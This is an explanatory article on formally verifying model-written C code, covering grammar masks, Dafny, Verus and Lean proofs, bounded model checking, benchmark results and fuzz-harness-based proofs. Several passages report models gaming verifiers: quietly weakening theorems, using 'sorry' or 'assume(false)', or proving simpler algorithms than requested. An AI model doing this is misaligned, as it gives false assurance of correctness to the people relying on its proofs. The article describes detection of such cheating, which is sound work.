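The way models split text into tokens suggests how this could happen. A model that normally writes ` =` as one token, including the space, may give the bare `=` a tiny probability. Once the mask removes ` =`, the most likely remaining token after `port` may be more letters, which are legal because they form a longer name. The model faces the same choice after each addition, so it could keep lengthening the name until it reaches the limit. If this is right, using a stronger model doesn't prevent the problem, because a model that gives the usual spacing a very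 high probability leaves very little for anything else.

Removing comments or dotted keys from the grammar did no harm, so the size of a gap in a grammar is a poor guide to its effect. The effect depends on how often the model would have used the missing feature and whether it has a natural alternative. Someone who writes a grammar for C should therefore test it, including its rules for spaces, on code from the model that will use it.

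### Reasoning before the code

Models often do better on hard problems if they first write out their reasoning, a practice called chain-of-thought. A mask that allows only the final answer prevents this. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) shows that the resulting loss in performance can be fundamental.

The proof concerns rules that allow only a finite set of answers, such as "yes" and "no". A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only limited computation before each token. If its first token has to be the answer, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. Deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another is widely believed to lie outside that class. If the model can write intermediate steps first, it can use them as working memory, and a suitably built model can then run any computer program.

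The proof doesn't cover ordinary programming languages, which allow infinitely many texts. In C, for example, a grammar mask would let a model write its reasoning in a comment at the top of the file.

CRANE, the method of Banerjee and colleagues, applies the mask only to the answer and lets the model write everything else freely. The mask turns on when the model writes an opening marker, such as `<<`, and turns off at the closing marker. The table gives accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems in which the model must write a formula.

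| Model | No reasoning, no mask | Mask throughout | Reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 27% | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 12% | 13% | 21% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 42% | 42% | 42% | 45% |
| QwQ 32B | 37% | 38% | 43% | 46% |

Comparing the first two columns separates the effect of the mask from the effect of losing the reasoning. When the models didn't reason, adding the mask did no harm, and across all nine models it never lowered the score by more than one point. So the loss from masking throughout comes from the missing reasoning. When the models reasoned without a mask, their formulas contained syntax errors more often. With Qwen2.5-Math, 82% of the formulas were valid, compared with 94% under CRANE.

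Qwen2.5-Math wrote more with CRANE, about 159 tokens per problem compared with 27 when the mask was on throughout. CRANE's guarantee is also weaker, because the mask never switches on if the model doesn't write the opening marker.

A grammar that allows comments may still not give the model enough room to reason. Banerjee and colleagues also had models translate English statements into formal logic, using a grammar that allowed reasoning in comments. Llama 3.1 8B got 39.4% right when that grammar applied throughout and 46.3% with CRANE. For code, it is simplest to let the model reason in plain text and start masking where the program begins. A model writing `average` could then work out that the sum might overflow before choosing a type for `sum`.

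## How a finished program is proved correct or refuted

Three kinds of tool can verify a finished program. Deductive verifiers prove properties for inputs of any size, but someone has to supply an invariant for each loop. Proof assistants can handle almost any property if someone writes the whole proof. Model checkers need the least human help, but they usually cover only a limited number of loop iterations.

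### Proving the loop in `average`

A deductive verifier such as Dafny or Verus takes a program with its contracts, its loop invariants and any intermediate statements the proof needs. According to Deng and colleagues, the verifier turns these into formulas called proof obligations. If all of them are true, the program meets its contract. An SMT solver then searches for values that would make an obligation false. If it proves that none exist, the obligation holds.

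Here is the loop from `average`, rewritten with `while` so that every step is visible:

```c
int s = 0;
int i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    s = s + a[i];
    i = i + 1;
}
return s / n;
```

Suppose for now that integers can be as large as they like. Let *S*(*k*) be the exact sum of the first *k* elements, so that *S*(0) = 0 and *S*(*k* + 1) = *S*(*k*) + *a*[*k*]. Under the contract from section 1, *n* is at least 1 and the result is *S*(*n*) divided by *n*, with the fraction dropped. The invariant from section 4, that *s* is the sum of the first *i* elements, also needs limits on *i*:

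*s* = *S*(*i*) and 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n*

The verifier can't go through the passes one at a time, because *n* could be anything. It proves three obligations instead, which lecture notes from the University of Washington (2020) set out in general form. For this loop they are:

1. The invariant is true at the start: if *n* ≥ 1, then 0 = *S*(0) and 0 ≤ 0 ≤ *n*.
2. Each pass preserves it: if *s* = *S*(*i*), 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* and *i* < *n*, then *s* + *a*[*i*] = *S*(*i* + 1) and 0 ≤ *i* + 1 ≤ *n*.
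3. It is sufficient at the end: if *s* = *S*(*i*), 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* and *i* ≥ *n*, then *s* = *S*(*n*).

The first obligation follows from the definition of *S*(0). In the second, *s* + *a*[*i*] equals *S*(*i*) + *a*[*i*], which is *S*(*i* + 1) by definition, and *i* + 1 is at most *n* because *i* is a whole number below *n*. In the third, *i* is both at most *n* and at least *n*, so it equals *n*. The second obligation covers every *s* and *i* that satisfy the invariant, so proving it once is enough for every pass of the loop.

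The tool adds a few smaller obligations. When the program reads `a[i]`, *i* must be at least 0 and less than *n*, which the invariant and the loop condition guarantee. The divisor isn't zero because *n* ≥ 1. To prove that the loop stops, the verifier needs a quantity that gets smaller on each pass but never drops below zero, such as *n* − *i*.

The mistakes from section 1 break particular obligations. If the loop starts at `i = 1`, the first obligation requires 0 = *S*(1), which is false unless `a[0]` is 0. If the condition is `i <= n`, a pass can begin with *i* = *n*. The program then reads `a[n]`, and the second obligation fails because *i* + 1 exceeds *n*.

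### When integers can overflow

In C, `s` has 32 bits, so the addition brings another obligation:

−2³¹ ≤ *s* + *a*[*i*] ≤ 2³¹ − 1

The proof fails because the program is wrong. The sum overflows for an array that holds 2,000,000,000 twice, so no invariant can make the proof succeed.

One repair is to narrow the precondition, for example to arrays of at most a million elements, each between −1,000 and 1,000. Verus' *Proving Absence of Overflow* does this for a function that adds two numbers, by requiring both to be below a million. It also describes checked addition, which returns a special value if the result doesn't fit. Both repairs change the function's contract with its callers, but declaring `s` as a 64-bit `long long` doesn't.

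The program with `long long` is correct, but the proof still fails at first. The invariant says that *s* equals *S*(*i*), and the verifier has only the step-by-step definition of *S*. Showing that *S*(*i*) can't be enormous takes an induction over *i*, which SMT solvers generally don't attempt by themselves. The programmer can supply the missing fact by adding it to the invariant:

−2³¹ · *i* ≤ *s* ≤ (2³¹ − 1) · *i*

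Each pass adds one element between −2³¹ and 2³¹ − 1 and raises *i* by 1, so the new line stays true. Since *i* never exceeds *n*, which is less than 2³¹, *s* stays between −2⁶² and 2⁶² and fits easily. At the end *i* equals *n*, so dividing the line by *n* shows that the average fits in an `int`.

### Why a failed proof doesn't mean a wrong program

Verus' *Recursive exec and proof functions, proofs by induction* gives a similar example. A function adds the numbers from 0 to *n* using 32-bit integers, and its precondition requires the final total to fit. Every partial total must then fit too, but Verus still reports a possible overflow. The error disappears when the programmer adds a lemma, proved by induction, that a larger *n* never gives a smaller total.

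A correct program can also fail verification because its invariant is too weak. According to Dafny's documentation, the verifier discards what it had established about any variable the loop changes, so after the loop it can use only the invariant and the fact that the loop condition is false. Suppose the programmer leaves *i* ≤ *n* out of the invariant for `average`. The solver can then choose *i* = *n* + 1 and *s* = *S*(*n* + 1), which viol ​ates the postcondition. No run reaches those values, but this invariant does not exclude them. An invariant must be strong enough to prove the postcondition and weak enough to follow from the precondition, according to the University of Maryland's *Hoare Logic* (2026), and there is no general procedure for finding one.

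The solver can also run out of time. If a formula only adds and compares integers, a solver can in principle always decide it. If the formula multiplies two variables, or includes a condition on every element of an array, the search may never end. Even `s / n` can cause this problem, because the divisor is a variable. The programmer can help by stating an intermediate step, such as "if *s* ≤ *M* · *n* and *n* ≥ 1, then *s* / *n* ≤ *M*". Deng and colleagues stopped each verifier after one minute. Under such a limit, a correct proof that passes on a fast machine can fail on a slow one.

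The programmer or model that gets the error message has to work out whether to change the program, the invariant or the hints to the solver.

### Writing the proof out in full

In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), a program is a mathematical object, defined in the same language as the theorems about it. This is the summing loop in Lean:

```lean
def total : List Int → Int
  | []      => 0
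  | x :: xs => x + total xs

def loop (s : Int) : List Int → Int
  | []      => s
  | x :: xs => loop (s + x) xs

theorem loop_total (xs : List Int) :
    ∀ s, loop s xs = s + total xs := by
  induction xs with
  | nil => intro s; simp [loop, total]
  | cons x xs ih => intro s; simp [loop, total, ih, Int.add_assoc]
```

Here `x :: xs` is a list with first element `x` and remaining elements `xs`. The function `total` defines the exact sum, and `loop` does what the C loop does, keeping a running total in `s`. The theorem is that, for every list and every starting value of `s`, `loop` returns that starting value plus the exact sum.

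The proof is by induction on the list. For an empty list, both sides equal `s`. For a longer list, `loop` moves on to `xs` with `s + x` as its running total. By the induction hypothesis, `ih`, the theorem holds for `xs`, so the result is `(s + x) + total xs`. Regrouping gives `s + (x + total xs)`, which is what the theorem requires.

Commands such as `induction` and `simp` are tactics, programs that search for proof steps. Tactics can be large and may contain bugs, but the bugs don't endanger the result, because a small program called the kernel checks each step of the complete proof that tactics must produce against the rules of the logic.

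It therefore doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) is a compiler researcher's account of having Claude Opus 4.6 prove in Rocq that one stage of a compiler is correct. The model wrote about 7,800 lines in roughly 96 hours, compiling its attempts and correcting them from the error messages. A comparable proof had taken the researcher several months by hand. The researcher gave directions and explained the reasoning where the model got stuck, but wrote no proof code. Someone still has to read the theorem, since models sometimes quietly weaken it to make it easier to prove.

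The Lean theorem also doesn't apply to C. Lean's `Int` has no largest value, so `loop` can't overflow in Lean. Proving something about the C function in a proof assistant requires a formal account of what C programs do. Verifiable C, a system for Rocq, provides one. *Verif_triang*, a chapter of its Software Foundations textbook, loads C functions into Rocq and proves theorems about them. The chapter also warns that *a* − *b* + *b* = *a* is false for Rocq's natural numbers. They have no negatives, so 3 − 5 is 0, and adding 5 gives 5.

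When a proof attempt in a proof assistant fails, the user usually has an unfinished proof and no verdict on the program. To refute the program, someone has to prove that it goes wrong on a particular input. The extra work shows in *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), where Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of a set of classical algorithm tasks in Dafny but only 7.8% of the same tasks in Lean, a proof assistant.

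### Searching for a run that fails

CBMC and ESBMC are bounded model checkers for C. They replace each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body and turn the result into one large formula. Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2023), in *The FormAI Dataset*, give its general form:

*I*(*x*₁) ∧ *T*(*x*₁, *x*₂) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *x*ₖ) ∧ (¬*φ*(*x*₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬*φ*(*x*ₖ))

Each *x* is a state of the program, meaning the current line and the values of all the variables. *I* is true if the first state is a possible starting point, *T* if each state leads to the next, and *φ* if a state obeys the rule. The whole formula is true if the states form a run that breaks the rule within *k* states. If the solver finds values that make the formula true, those values describe a failing run, called a counterexample. If no such values exist, no run of at most *k* states breaks the rule.

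To check one function, a developer writes a harness, a short program that calls it. This one calls `average` on an array of two elements:

```c
int main(void) {
    int a[2];
    average(a, 2);
}
```

The array has no initial values, so CBMC considers every value the elements could have. If the loop condition is `i <= n`, the counterexample amounts to this:

| Pass | `i` | Is `i <= 2` true? | Memory the program reads |
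|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | yes | `a[0]` |
| 2 | 1 | yes | `a[1]` |
| 3 | 2 | yes | `a[2]`, outside the array |

A developer can follow these steps or run the program on the same input, so a counterexample is much easier to use than a failed proof. The harness also exposes the overflow in the 32-bit `sum`, because the solver can assign 2,000,000,000 to both elements.

With a bound of two passes, though, the checker would not reach the faulty read. It can detect this by adding an unwinding assertion, which checks that the loop condition is false after the last copy of the body. Here 2 <= 2 is still true, so the assertion fails and the developer learns that the bound is too small.

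Once the condition is `i < n`, two passes are enough and the unwinding assertion holds. The checker has then covered every two-element array, but none with three elements. A harness could let `n` vary from 1 to 10, but arrays of 11 elements would still be unchecked. *Loop Contracts*, part of the documentation for the Rust model checker Kani, notes that limiting loop passes also limits the size of the inputs covered, and offers loop invariants as a way to remove the limit.

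Another method is k-induction. The checker first shows that the rule holds for the first *k* steps. It then shows that if the rule holds for *k* steps in a row, starting from any state, it also holds for the next step. Together these cover runs of every length. The second part can fail for a correct program because, as with a weak invariant, it may start from a state that no run reaches.

In practice, developers mostly rely on small bounds. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, examined 2,005 CBMC and Kani proofs from 24 open-source projects. About 54% set an explicit limit on loop passes, and the largest limit in such a proof was typically two. Only three projects used loop invariants. The median check took 0.62 seconds. Every project used unwinding assertions, so the low limits probably reflect short loops and small inputs more than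 missed faults.

Leaving out unwinding assertions can hide a fault completely. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that counts loop passes in a 32-bit `int`. ESBMC checked ten passes without these assertions and reported success. But large inputs make the loop run more than 2³¹ times, and the counter overflows. This happened in three of the eight test cases.

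Model checkers can also examine a design. TLA+ is a language for describing systems, and its checker, TLC, explores every state that a small model of the system can reach. *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java* (Eisele, 2026) gives the example of a shop's stock counter. The code checks that stock is above zero and then subtracts one. When one item is left, two customers can both pass the check before either subtraction happens, and stock falls to −1. Ordinary tests may never produce that order of events, but TLC tries every order the model allows. Its result applies to the model, so someone still has to confirm that the Java code behaves the same way.

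### Model checkers on large sets of generated code

Bounded model checkers need no hand-written proof, so researchers have run them over very large collections of model-written programs. The first such collection was FormAI, which Tihanyi and colleagues published in 2023. They had GPT-3.5 write 112,000 small C programs on subjects from board games to encryption, then ran the bounded model checker ESBMC on each, with a limit of 30 seconds and a bound of one loop pass. ESBMC found at least one violation in 51.24% of the programs.

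*How secure is AI-generated Code* (Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Nine models wrote 331,000 C programs, and 310,531 remained after near-duplicates were removed. This time ESBMC used k-induction and had 500 seconds per program. It found violations in 62.07% of the programs and verified 8.27%. It timed out on 26.99%, and the rest caused errors in the tool.

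The violation rate ranged from 51.3% for Llama 2 13B to 67.0% for Gemma 7B, but it is a poor way to rank the models. GPT-4o-mini had a lower rate than most, at 57.1%, but also the smallest share of verified programs, at 4.2%, because ESBMC timed out on more than a third of its code.

Some of the violations are also doubtful. About 28% were classed as buffer overflows in `scanf`, a function that reads input. Tihanyi and colleagues count two of these in a program that reads two integers with `scanf("%d", ...)`. That call writes a fixed-size integer, so it can't overflow the buffer, although a number too large for an `int` causes undefined behavior. Most of the other violations involved pointers, mainly the use of a pointer that might be null.

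Neither FormAI study compared its programs with human code. Mahmud and colleagues made that comparison in July 2026, using 7,223 C++ programs from three open-weight models and 1,695 accepted human solutions to the same competitive-programming tasks. ESBMC ran for up to 60 seconds per program, with a bound of ten passes.

| Study | Programs | Models | Violation found | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
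| FormAI, 2023 | 112,000 in C | GPT-3.5 | 51.2% | not comparable |
| FormAI-v2, 2024 | 310,531 in C | nine | 62.1% | 29.7% |
| Mahmud and colleagues, 2026 | 8,918 in C++ | three, plus human authors | 56.9% of model-written and 60.1% of human programs with a verdict | 60.1% |

Mahmud and colleagues ran the programs on tests with sanitizers, which detect memory errors and overflows during a run. They found errors in 9.3% of the model-written programs that compiled, compared with 2.6% of the human ones. The gap remained after they adjusted for how many tests each program passed. In the ESBMC results alone, however, the human code was slightly worse.

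ESBMC's result is weak evidence either way, because it reached a verdict on only 39.9% of the programs, and on a much larger share of the human-written ones. Its verdicts also depended on details unrelated to safety. A line that loads the C++ standard library, common in contest code, stopped ESBMC from reading thousands of programs until Mahmud and colleagues edited the source files. Two runs with the same settings disagreed on 537 programs because ESBMC times out more often when the machine is busier.

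A counterexample can depend on an input that the task rules out, because ESBMC allows any input. In one example, `n - 1` overflows if `n` is −2,147,483,648, although no contest problem would ask for a negative number of items. With an ordinary C++ library, the program would stop with an error before reaching that line, when it tried to create a list of `n` items, so this counterexample probably also depends on the simplified library that ESBMC substitutes for the real one. *Decalage* (2026), which ran ESBMC on C++ functions written by small models, found that most violations were in that substitute library. In the first round, only 27 of the 293 functions checked had a violation in the generated code.

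A study can also use a solver without verifying whole programs. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports vulnerabilities in 55.8% of 3,500 outputs from seven models. Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind the tool they used. The tool first looks for risky patterns such as `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, then uses the solver Z3 to check whether the multiplication can wrap around in 32 bits. On a 64-bit machine, no positive `int` makes that product wrap. Z3 found a bad input for 1,055 of the outputs, and the tool flagged the rest of the 55.8% from patterns alone.

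All of these studies found that unsafe operations are common in model-written C and C++. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey by the tool's developers, describes the faults in FormAI as similar to those in human code. The exact rates depend heavily on settings and are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which none of the studies tested.

### Which properties need a contract

ESBMC could check hundreds of thousands of programs without a description of what each was meant to do, because it enforced generic properties that come from the C language and apply to any C program. No program should read outside its memory, use a null pointer, divide by zero or overflow a signed integer.

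Whether a function can fail depends on how the rest of the program calls it. If ESBMC checks `average` by itself with no precondition, it can set `n` to 0 and report a division by zero. If it starts from `main` and analyzes every call, it needs no contract for `average`, only some assumption about what users may type.

Termination is also generic, because "every loop stops" means the same for all programs, but a deductive verifier may need help finding a quantity that shrinks on each pass. Some programs, such as web servers, are supposed to run forever, so someone has to say whether a program should terminate. Someone also has to say whether unsigned integers should wrap around, which C allows, because wrapping is a mistake in a bank balance but normal in a hash function.

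Checking many security rules also requires more than the rules of C. For example, Tihanyi and colleagues point out that ESBMC can't detect SQL injection, in which a user's input changes the meaning of a database query, because it would need a model of how the database interprets queries.

A function whose whole body is `return 0;` passes every generic check. The verifier can reject it as a version of `average` only if it has a postcondition that defines an average. Kolyakov and colleagues found custom properties in 22 of the 24 projects. One is that an addition function returns the exact sum if it fits and the largest possible integer otherwise. Another is that, if encryption fails, the output buffer is either unchanged or filled with zeros.

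## Getting a model to write programs and proofs that pass

Specialists, who were scarce and slow, used to write the invariants, lemmas and proofs that verifiers need. Language models can now write them. A poor model fails more often, but the guarantee is just as strong for any program that passes the verifier.

### The repair loop

A model's first proof often fails, so most systems use a repair loop. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, use a typical one. Vericoding is their name for the task: the model receives a formal contract and has to write a program together with a proof that it meets the contract. The loop runs as follows:

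1. The software gives the model a file with the contract in it and blanks for the program and the proof.
2. The model fills in the blanks.
3. A script searches the new text for known ways of getting around the verifier.
4. The verifier runs on the completed file.
5. If the file passes both checks, the loop ends. Otherwise the software sends the file and the error messages back to the model, which tries again from step 2.
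6. After a fixed number of attempts, the software records a failure.

The limit was five attempts for most tasks and ten for a hard set on arithmetic with very large numbers.

For the average function, the file might contain this contract in Dafny:

```dafny
function Sum(a: seq<int>): int {
  if |a| == 0 then 0 else Sum(a[..|a|-1]) + a[|a|-1]
}

method Average(a: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |a| > 0
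  ensures r == Sum(a) / |a|
```

Here `seq<int>` is a list of integers, `|a|` is the length of `a`, and `a[..k]` is the first *k* elements of `a`. The precondition follows `requires` and the postcondition follows `ensures`. Dafny's integers have no largest value, so the sum can't overflow. In a division like this one, Dafny rounds −1.5 to −2 while C rounds it to −1, so this contract differs slightly from the one in section 1.

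A run of the loop might go like this:

1. The model writes a correct loop with the invariant `s == Sum(a[..i])`. Dafny reports that `a[..i]` might reach past the end of the list.
2. The model adds the invariant `0 <= i <= |a|`. Dafny now reports that it can't prove that each pass preserves the first invariant.
3. The model adds a hint inside the loop: the first *i* elements of `a[..i+1]` are the same as `a[..i]`. The solver can now apply the definition of `Sum`. The remaining error is that Dafny can't prove the postcondition.
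4. The model adds a second hint after the loop, that `a[..i]` is now the whole list, and the file passes.

The finished body is:

```dafny
{
  var s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |a|
    invariant s == Sum(a[..i])
  {
    assert a[..i+1][..i] == a[..i];
    s := s + a[i];
    i := i + 1;
  }
  assert a[..i] == a;
  r := s / |a|;
}
```

The program was correct from the first attempt, and only the proof needed repairs. If the loop had started at 1, the program would have needed a repair instead.

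Step 3 is there because verifiers let users skip parts of a proof. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. In Dafny and Verus, `assume` makes the verifier accept a statement without proof, and after `assume(false)` it accepts everything, since anything follows from a false statement. These commands let a programmer finish one part of a proof before starting another, but a model can use them to pass without proving anything. In Bursuc and colleagues' Verus tasks, the blank initially contains `assume(false)`, so an unchanged file would pass the verifier.

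### What the model is given and what it has to write

Success rates depend heavily on how much the model is given. Bursuc and colleagues gave it a contract, while Zhao and colleagues gave it a contract and an English description of a well-known algorithm. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tested models on CLEVER, a 2025 benchmark in which the model starts from an English description and has to write the contract too.

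| Test | Given | Written by the model | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, 2025 | contract | program and proof | Dafny 82%, Verus 44%, Lean 27% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | contract and description | program and proof | Dafny 43%, Verus 25%, Lean 14% |
| Sosso and colleagues, 2026 | description | contract, program and proofs | Lean 37% |

An easier task is to add only the invariants and hints to a program that already has a contract. Bursuc and colleagues report that models' success rate on this task in Dafny rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

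Their own benchmark has 12,504 contracts drawn from older verification benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries. They tested models on the 10,868 that passed their quality checks. In one task, the model has to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits, lowest digit first. The contract defines a list's value as its first digit plus twice the value of the rest, so `[0, 1, 1]` is 6. The result must contain only 0s and 1s, and its value must equal the sum of the two input values.

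The Lean and Verus versions of this contract match almost line for line, but the model has to do different work to satisfy each. In Lean, the function that defines the value of a list is ordinary code, so a program can call it, add the two numbers and convert the total back to digits. Verus allows the corresponding function only in contracts and proofs, so the program has to add digit by digit and carry. Bursuc and colleagues let the model change its program between attempts, so it can look for a version that is easier to prove correct.

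Adding an English description to the contract made no significant difference, probably because the contract already states the task.

The Dafny and Lean rates alone don't show how much harder Lean is, because the tasks differ. Of the 6,368 Lean tasks that passed the quality checks, 4,006 came from a collection with no Dafny or Verus version. Some of those require several functions that work together, such as heap insertion and removal, with a proof that removing every element gives a sorted list.

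### Textbook algorithms

Zhao and colleagues built AlgoVeri to make the comparison fair, giving each of its 77 algorithms the same contract in all three languages. They also chose harder problems, arguing that simple tasks had inflated the earlier success rates.

One of the harder problems is a red-black tree, a search tree whose nodes are colored red or black to keep it balanced. Every path down from the root must pass the same number of black nodes. A rotation moves only a few neighboring nodes, so a verifier can check the result locally. But inserting an element can involve several such changes, and the proof has to show that the rule still holds for every path. For problems like this, the model often has to invent variables that exist only for the proof, such as the set of nodes a search has visited so far.

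In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the share of tasks on which the verifier accepted the model's file. The second is the share that also passed a check by another language model, which looked for cheating and for algorithms other than the one requested.

| Model | Separate runs × repair rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1 × 8 | 49.4% → 42.9% | 14.3% → 11.7% | 23.4% → 11.7% |
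| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 × 15 | 55.8% → 40.3% | 26.0% → 24.7% | 9.1% → 7.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1 × 15 | 41.6% → 30.5% | 7.8% → 6.5% | 5.2% → 5.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 × 15 | 21.0% → 13.5% | 7.7% → 7.0% | 12.6% → 7.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 × 15 | 44.2% → 28.6% | 13.0% → 10.4% | 26.0% → 14.3% |

The second check rejected files for two reasons. Some models had used `sorry` or assumed a contradiction, so they had proved nothing. Others had proved a simpler algorithm than the one requested. For example, a model might write union-find, which keeps track of which items belong to the same group, without the step that makes it fast. Such a program meets its contract, which doesn't cover speed, and a user who cares only about the answer could accept it.

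Repair rounds helped the stronger model much more. Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate in Dafny nearly tripled between its first attempt and the fifteenth repair. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, stopped improving early, and Zhao and colleagues found that it did at least as well when they used the same amount of compute for fresh attempts instead of repairs.

Fresh attempts also have limits. A single run of GPT-OSS-120B solved 13.5% of the Dafny tasks, and ten runs solved 28.6%. If every task had the same 13.5% chance of success on each run, ten runs would have solved about 77%, so most of the unsolved tasks were probably too hard for the model rather than missed by bad luck.

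The language also affected where models got stuck. In Dafny, they could usually write valid code and work on the logic. In Verus, which checks how a program uses memory as well as what it computes, they often failed to write code that parsed. In Lean, they struggled to find the right proof steps and sometimes used tactics or lemmas that don't exist. A grammar mask could prevent the parsing errors, but it wouldn't stop a model from citing a nonexistent lemma or writing a wrong invariant.

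### Starting from an English description

CLEVER has 161 small programming tasks in Lean, adapted from HumanEval. The model must first write a contract from the English description without seeing the benchmark's own, then prove that the two are equivalent. Finally, it must write a program and prove that the program meets the benchmark's contract.

When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best systems completed this whole sequence for only one of the 161 tasks, with a 600-second limit. Verina, a similar 189-task Lean benchmark from the same year, checks the model's contract mostly with tests and doesn't require a proof of equivalence. VeriContest, from 2026, also requires the model to write the contract, but in Rust with Verus.

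Sosso and colleagues tested three agents on CLEVER: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with Kimi K2.5. Each agent could edit the file, run Lean, read the errors and search Lean's mathematical library for lemmas, so it ran its own repair loop and chose what to try next. By CLEVER's own standard, the best result was 59 of 161 problems solved.

Proving was rarely the obstacle. In its first pass through the contract stage, Claude Code proved its contract equivalent to the benchmark's for 59 tasks and ran out of time on four. For the other 98, it argued that the two contracts weren't equivalent, so no proof was possible. It blamed the benchmark's contract in 66 cases, its own in nine, and both in one. In the remaining 22, it judged both contracts to be reasonable readings of the description. The CLEVER team later agreed that 80 of the benchmark's 161 contracts were faulty.

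On the tasks with sound contracts and definitions, the agents' end-to-end success rate was between 75.2% and 96.2%. A model's contract didn't have to match the benchmark's, as long as the agent judged it a valid reading of the description. Sosso and colleagues systematically inspected only Claude Code's outputs. The 96.2% is therefore less reliable than the 59 of 161, but probably closer to what the agents can do on small functions.

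Much of the gain over 2025 seems to come from letting the model work as an agent. Sosso and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which the programs were already written and the models only had to supply the proofs. A specialized prover solved 54.0%, and general reasoning models solved at most 23.6%. In Sosso and colleagues' own tests, the agents also wrote the programs, and they proved between 67.9% and 92.3% of those with sound contracts.

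None of these benchmarks tested the strongest models of autumn 2026. The latest evidence comes from work on full-size software, which is much larger than any benchmark task.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, published proofs about 123 open-source libraries that people had written long before. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the libraries' compiled code, a kind of work that had previously taken experts years.

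The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each therefore already had at least one fuzz harness, a short function that takes an arbitrary string of bytes and passes it to the library. A harness for `average` might look like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    int n = size / sizeof(int);
    if (n > 0) average((int *)data, n);
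    return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer reports any input that makes this function crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language summary, software automatically converted such tests into formal specifications. For the harness above, the result would amount to this:

> For every string of bytes shorter than 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

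EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports these properties, this size limit, and a count of 239 harnesses across the 123 libraries. More than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs fall below the limit, so no fuzzer could try them all.

Many verification projects never start because nobody has written a contract. This approach solves that problem because the harness already contains the precondition. In the example, whoever wrote `if (n > 0)` decided that an empty array isn't a fair test. The postcondition for every library is that it shouldn't crash. However, the proof covers only the code that a harness calls, in the way the harness calls it.

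### What a proof about machine code covers

Claude proved these statements about compiled programs for RISC-V, a family of processors with a simple, open instruction set. Such a proof needs a machine model, a mathematical description of what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. The machine model must also describe how the operating system responds when the program requests memory or reads a file.

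Proving a loop works much as it does for source code, but the invariant describes registers. For `average`, it would state that one register holds *i*, that another holds the sum so far, and that the address of the next read lies inside the array. The advantage is that the proof applies to the instructions the machine will run, so it fails if a compiler bug produces the wrong ones.

Some of the faults in `average` look different at this level, because an ordinary RISC-V build has no signed overflow in the sense of the C standard. The addition instruction wraps around, so a sum of 4,000,000,000 becomes negative and the program continues. A no-crash theorem would be true of that program, and also of the one whose loop starts at `i = 1`, because a wrong average isn't a crash. The loop with `i <= n` reads outside the array, which is a memory error.

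The result of dividing by zero depends on the processor. RISC-V returns −1 and continues, while an x86 processor raises an error that normally ends the program. Without the `n > 0` test, `average` could be proved not to crash on RISC-V and still crash on an x86 laptop.

Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that Anthropic itself noted the difference between the machine it modeled and the ones most people use. The proofs are about RISC-V programs linked with musl, a small implementation of the standard C library. Most people run the same libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a larger implementation called glibc, which they load when the program starts instead of building it in. According to OpenNET, the proofs also don't cover hardware errors or programs with several threads.

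### Bugs that fuzzing had missed

According to OpenNET, Claude found hundreds of bugs while trying to write the proofs, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Fuzzers had been running on all the libraries but had not found the bugs.

A proof attempt can find such bugs because it has to show that every memory access is in bounds for every input. A fuzzer finds an overflow only if it produces an input that triggers it, and some overflows need a very large file or a rare combination of fields. If no invariant proves that an access is in bounds, the model can work out what would make the access fail and try to build an input that does so. When a harness can reach such a bug, the no-crash statement is false for the original library, so the finished proof must be about a repaired version.

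The same project went beyond crashes in one case. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows RFC 1950, the published description of the zlib format. The proof concerns what the code computes, so someone had to turn the RFC into a formal specification, which a fuzz harness could not have supplied.

The list of 123 libraries includes only successes, so it doesn't give a success rate as a benchmark would. It does show that a model can now complete proofs about real programs with many thousands of instructions, far beyond the textbook algorithms in AlgoVeri.

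### Proofs for x86 and for Signal

In mid-September 2026, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 set out to do similar work for x86, using language models guided by human experts. At the end of October they published a Lean proof that covers a complete run of a small x86 program linked with glibc, from when Linux starts the program, through memory allocation, input and output, until the program exits. Leip believes the proof is the first of its kind.

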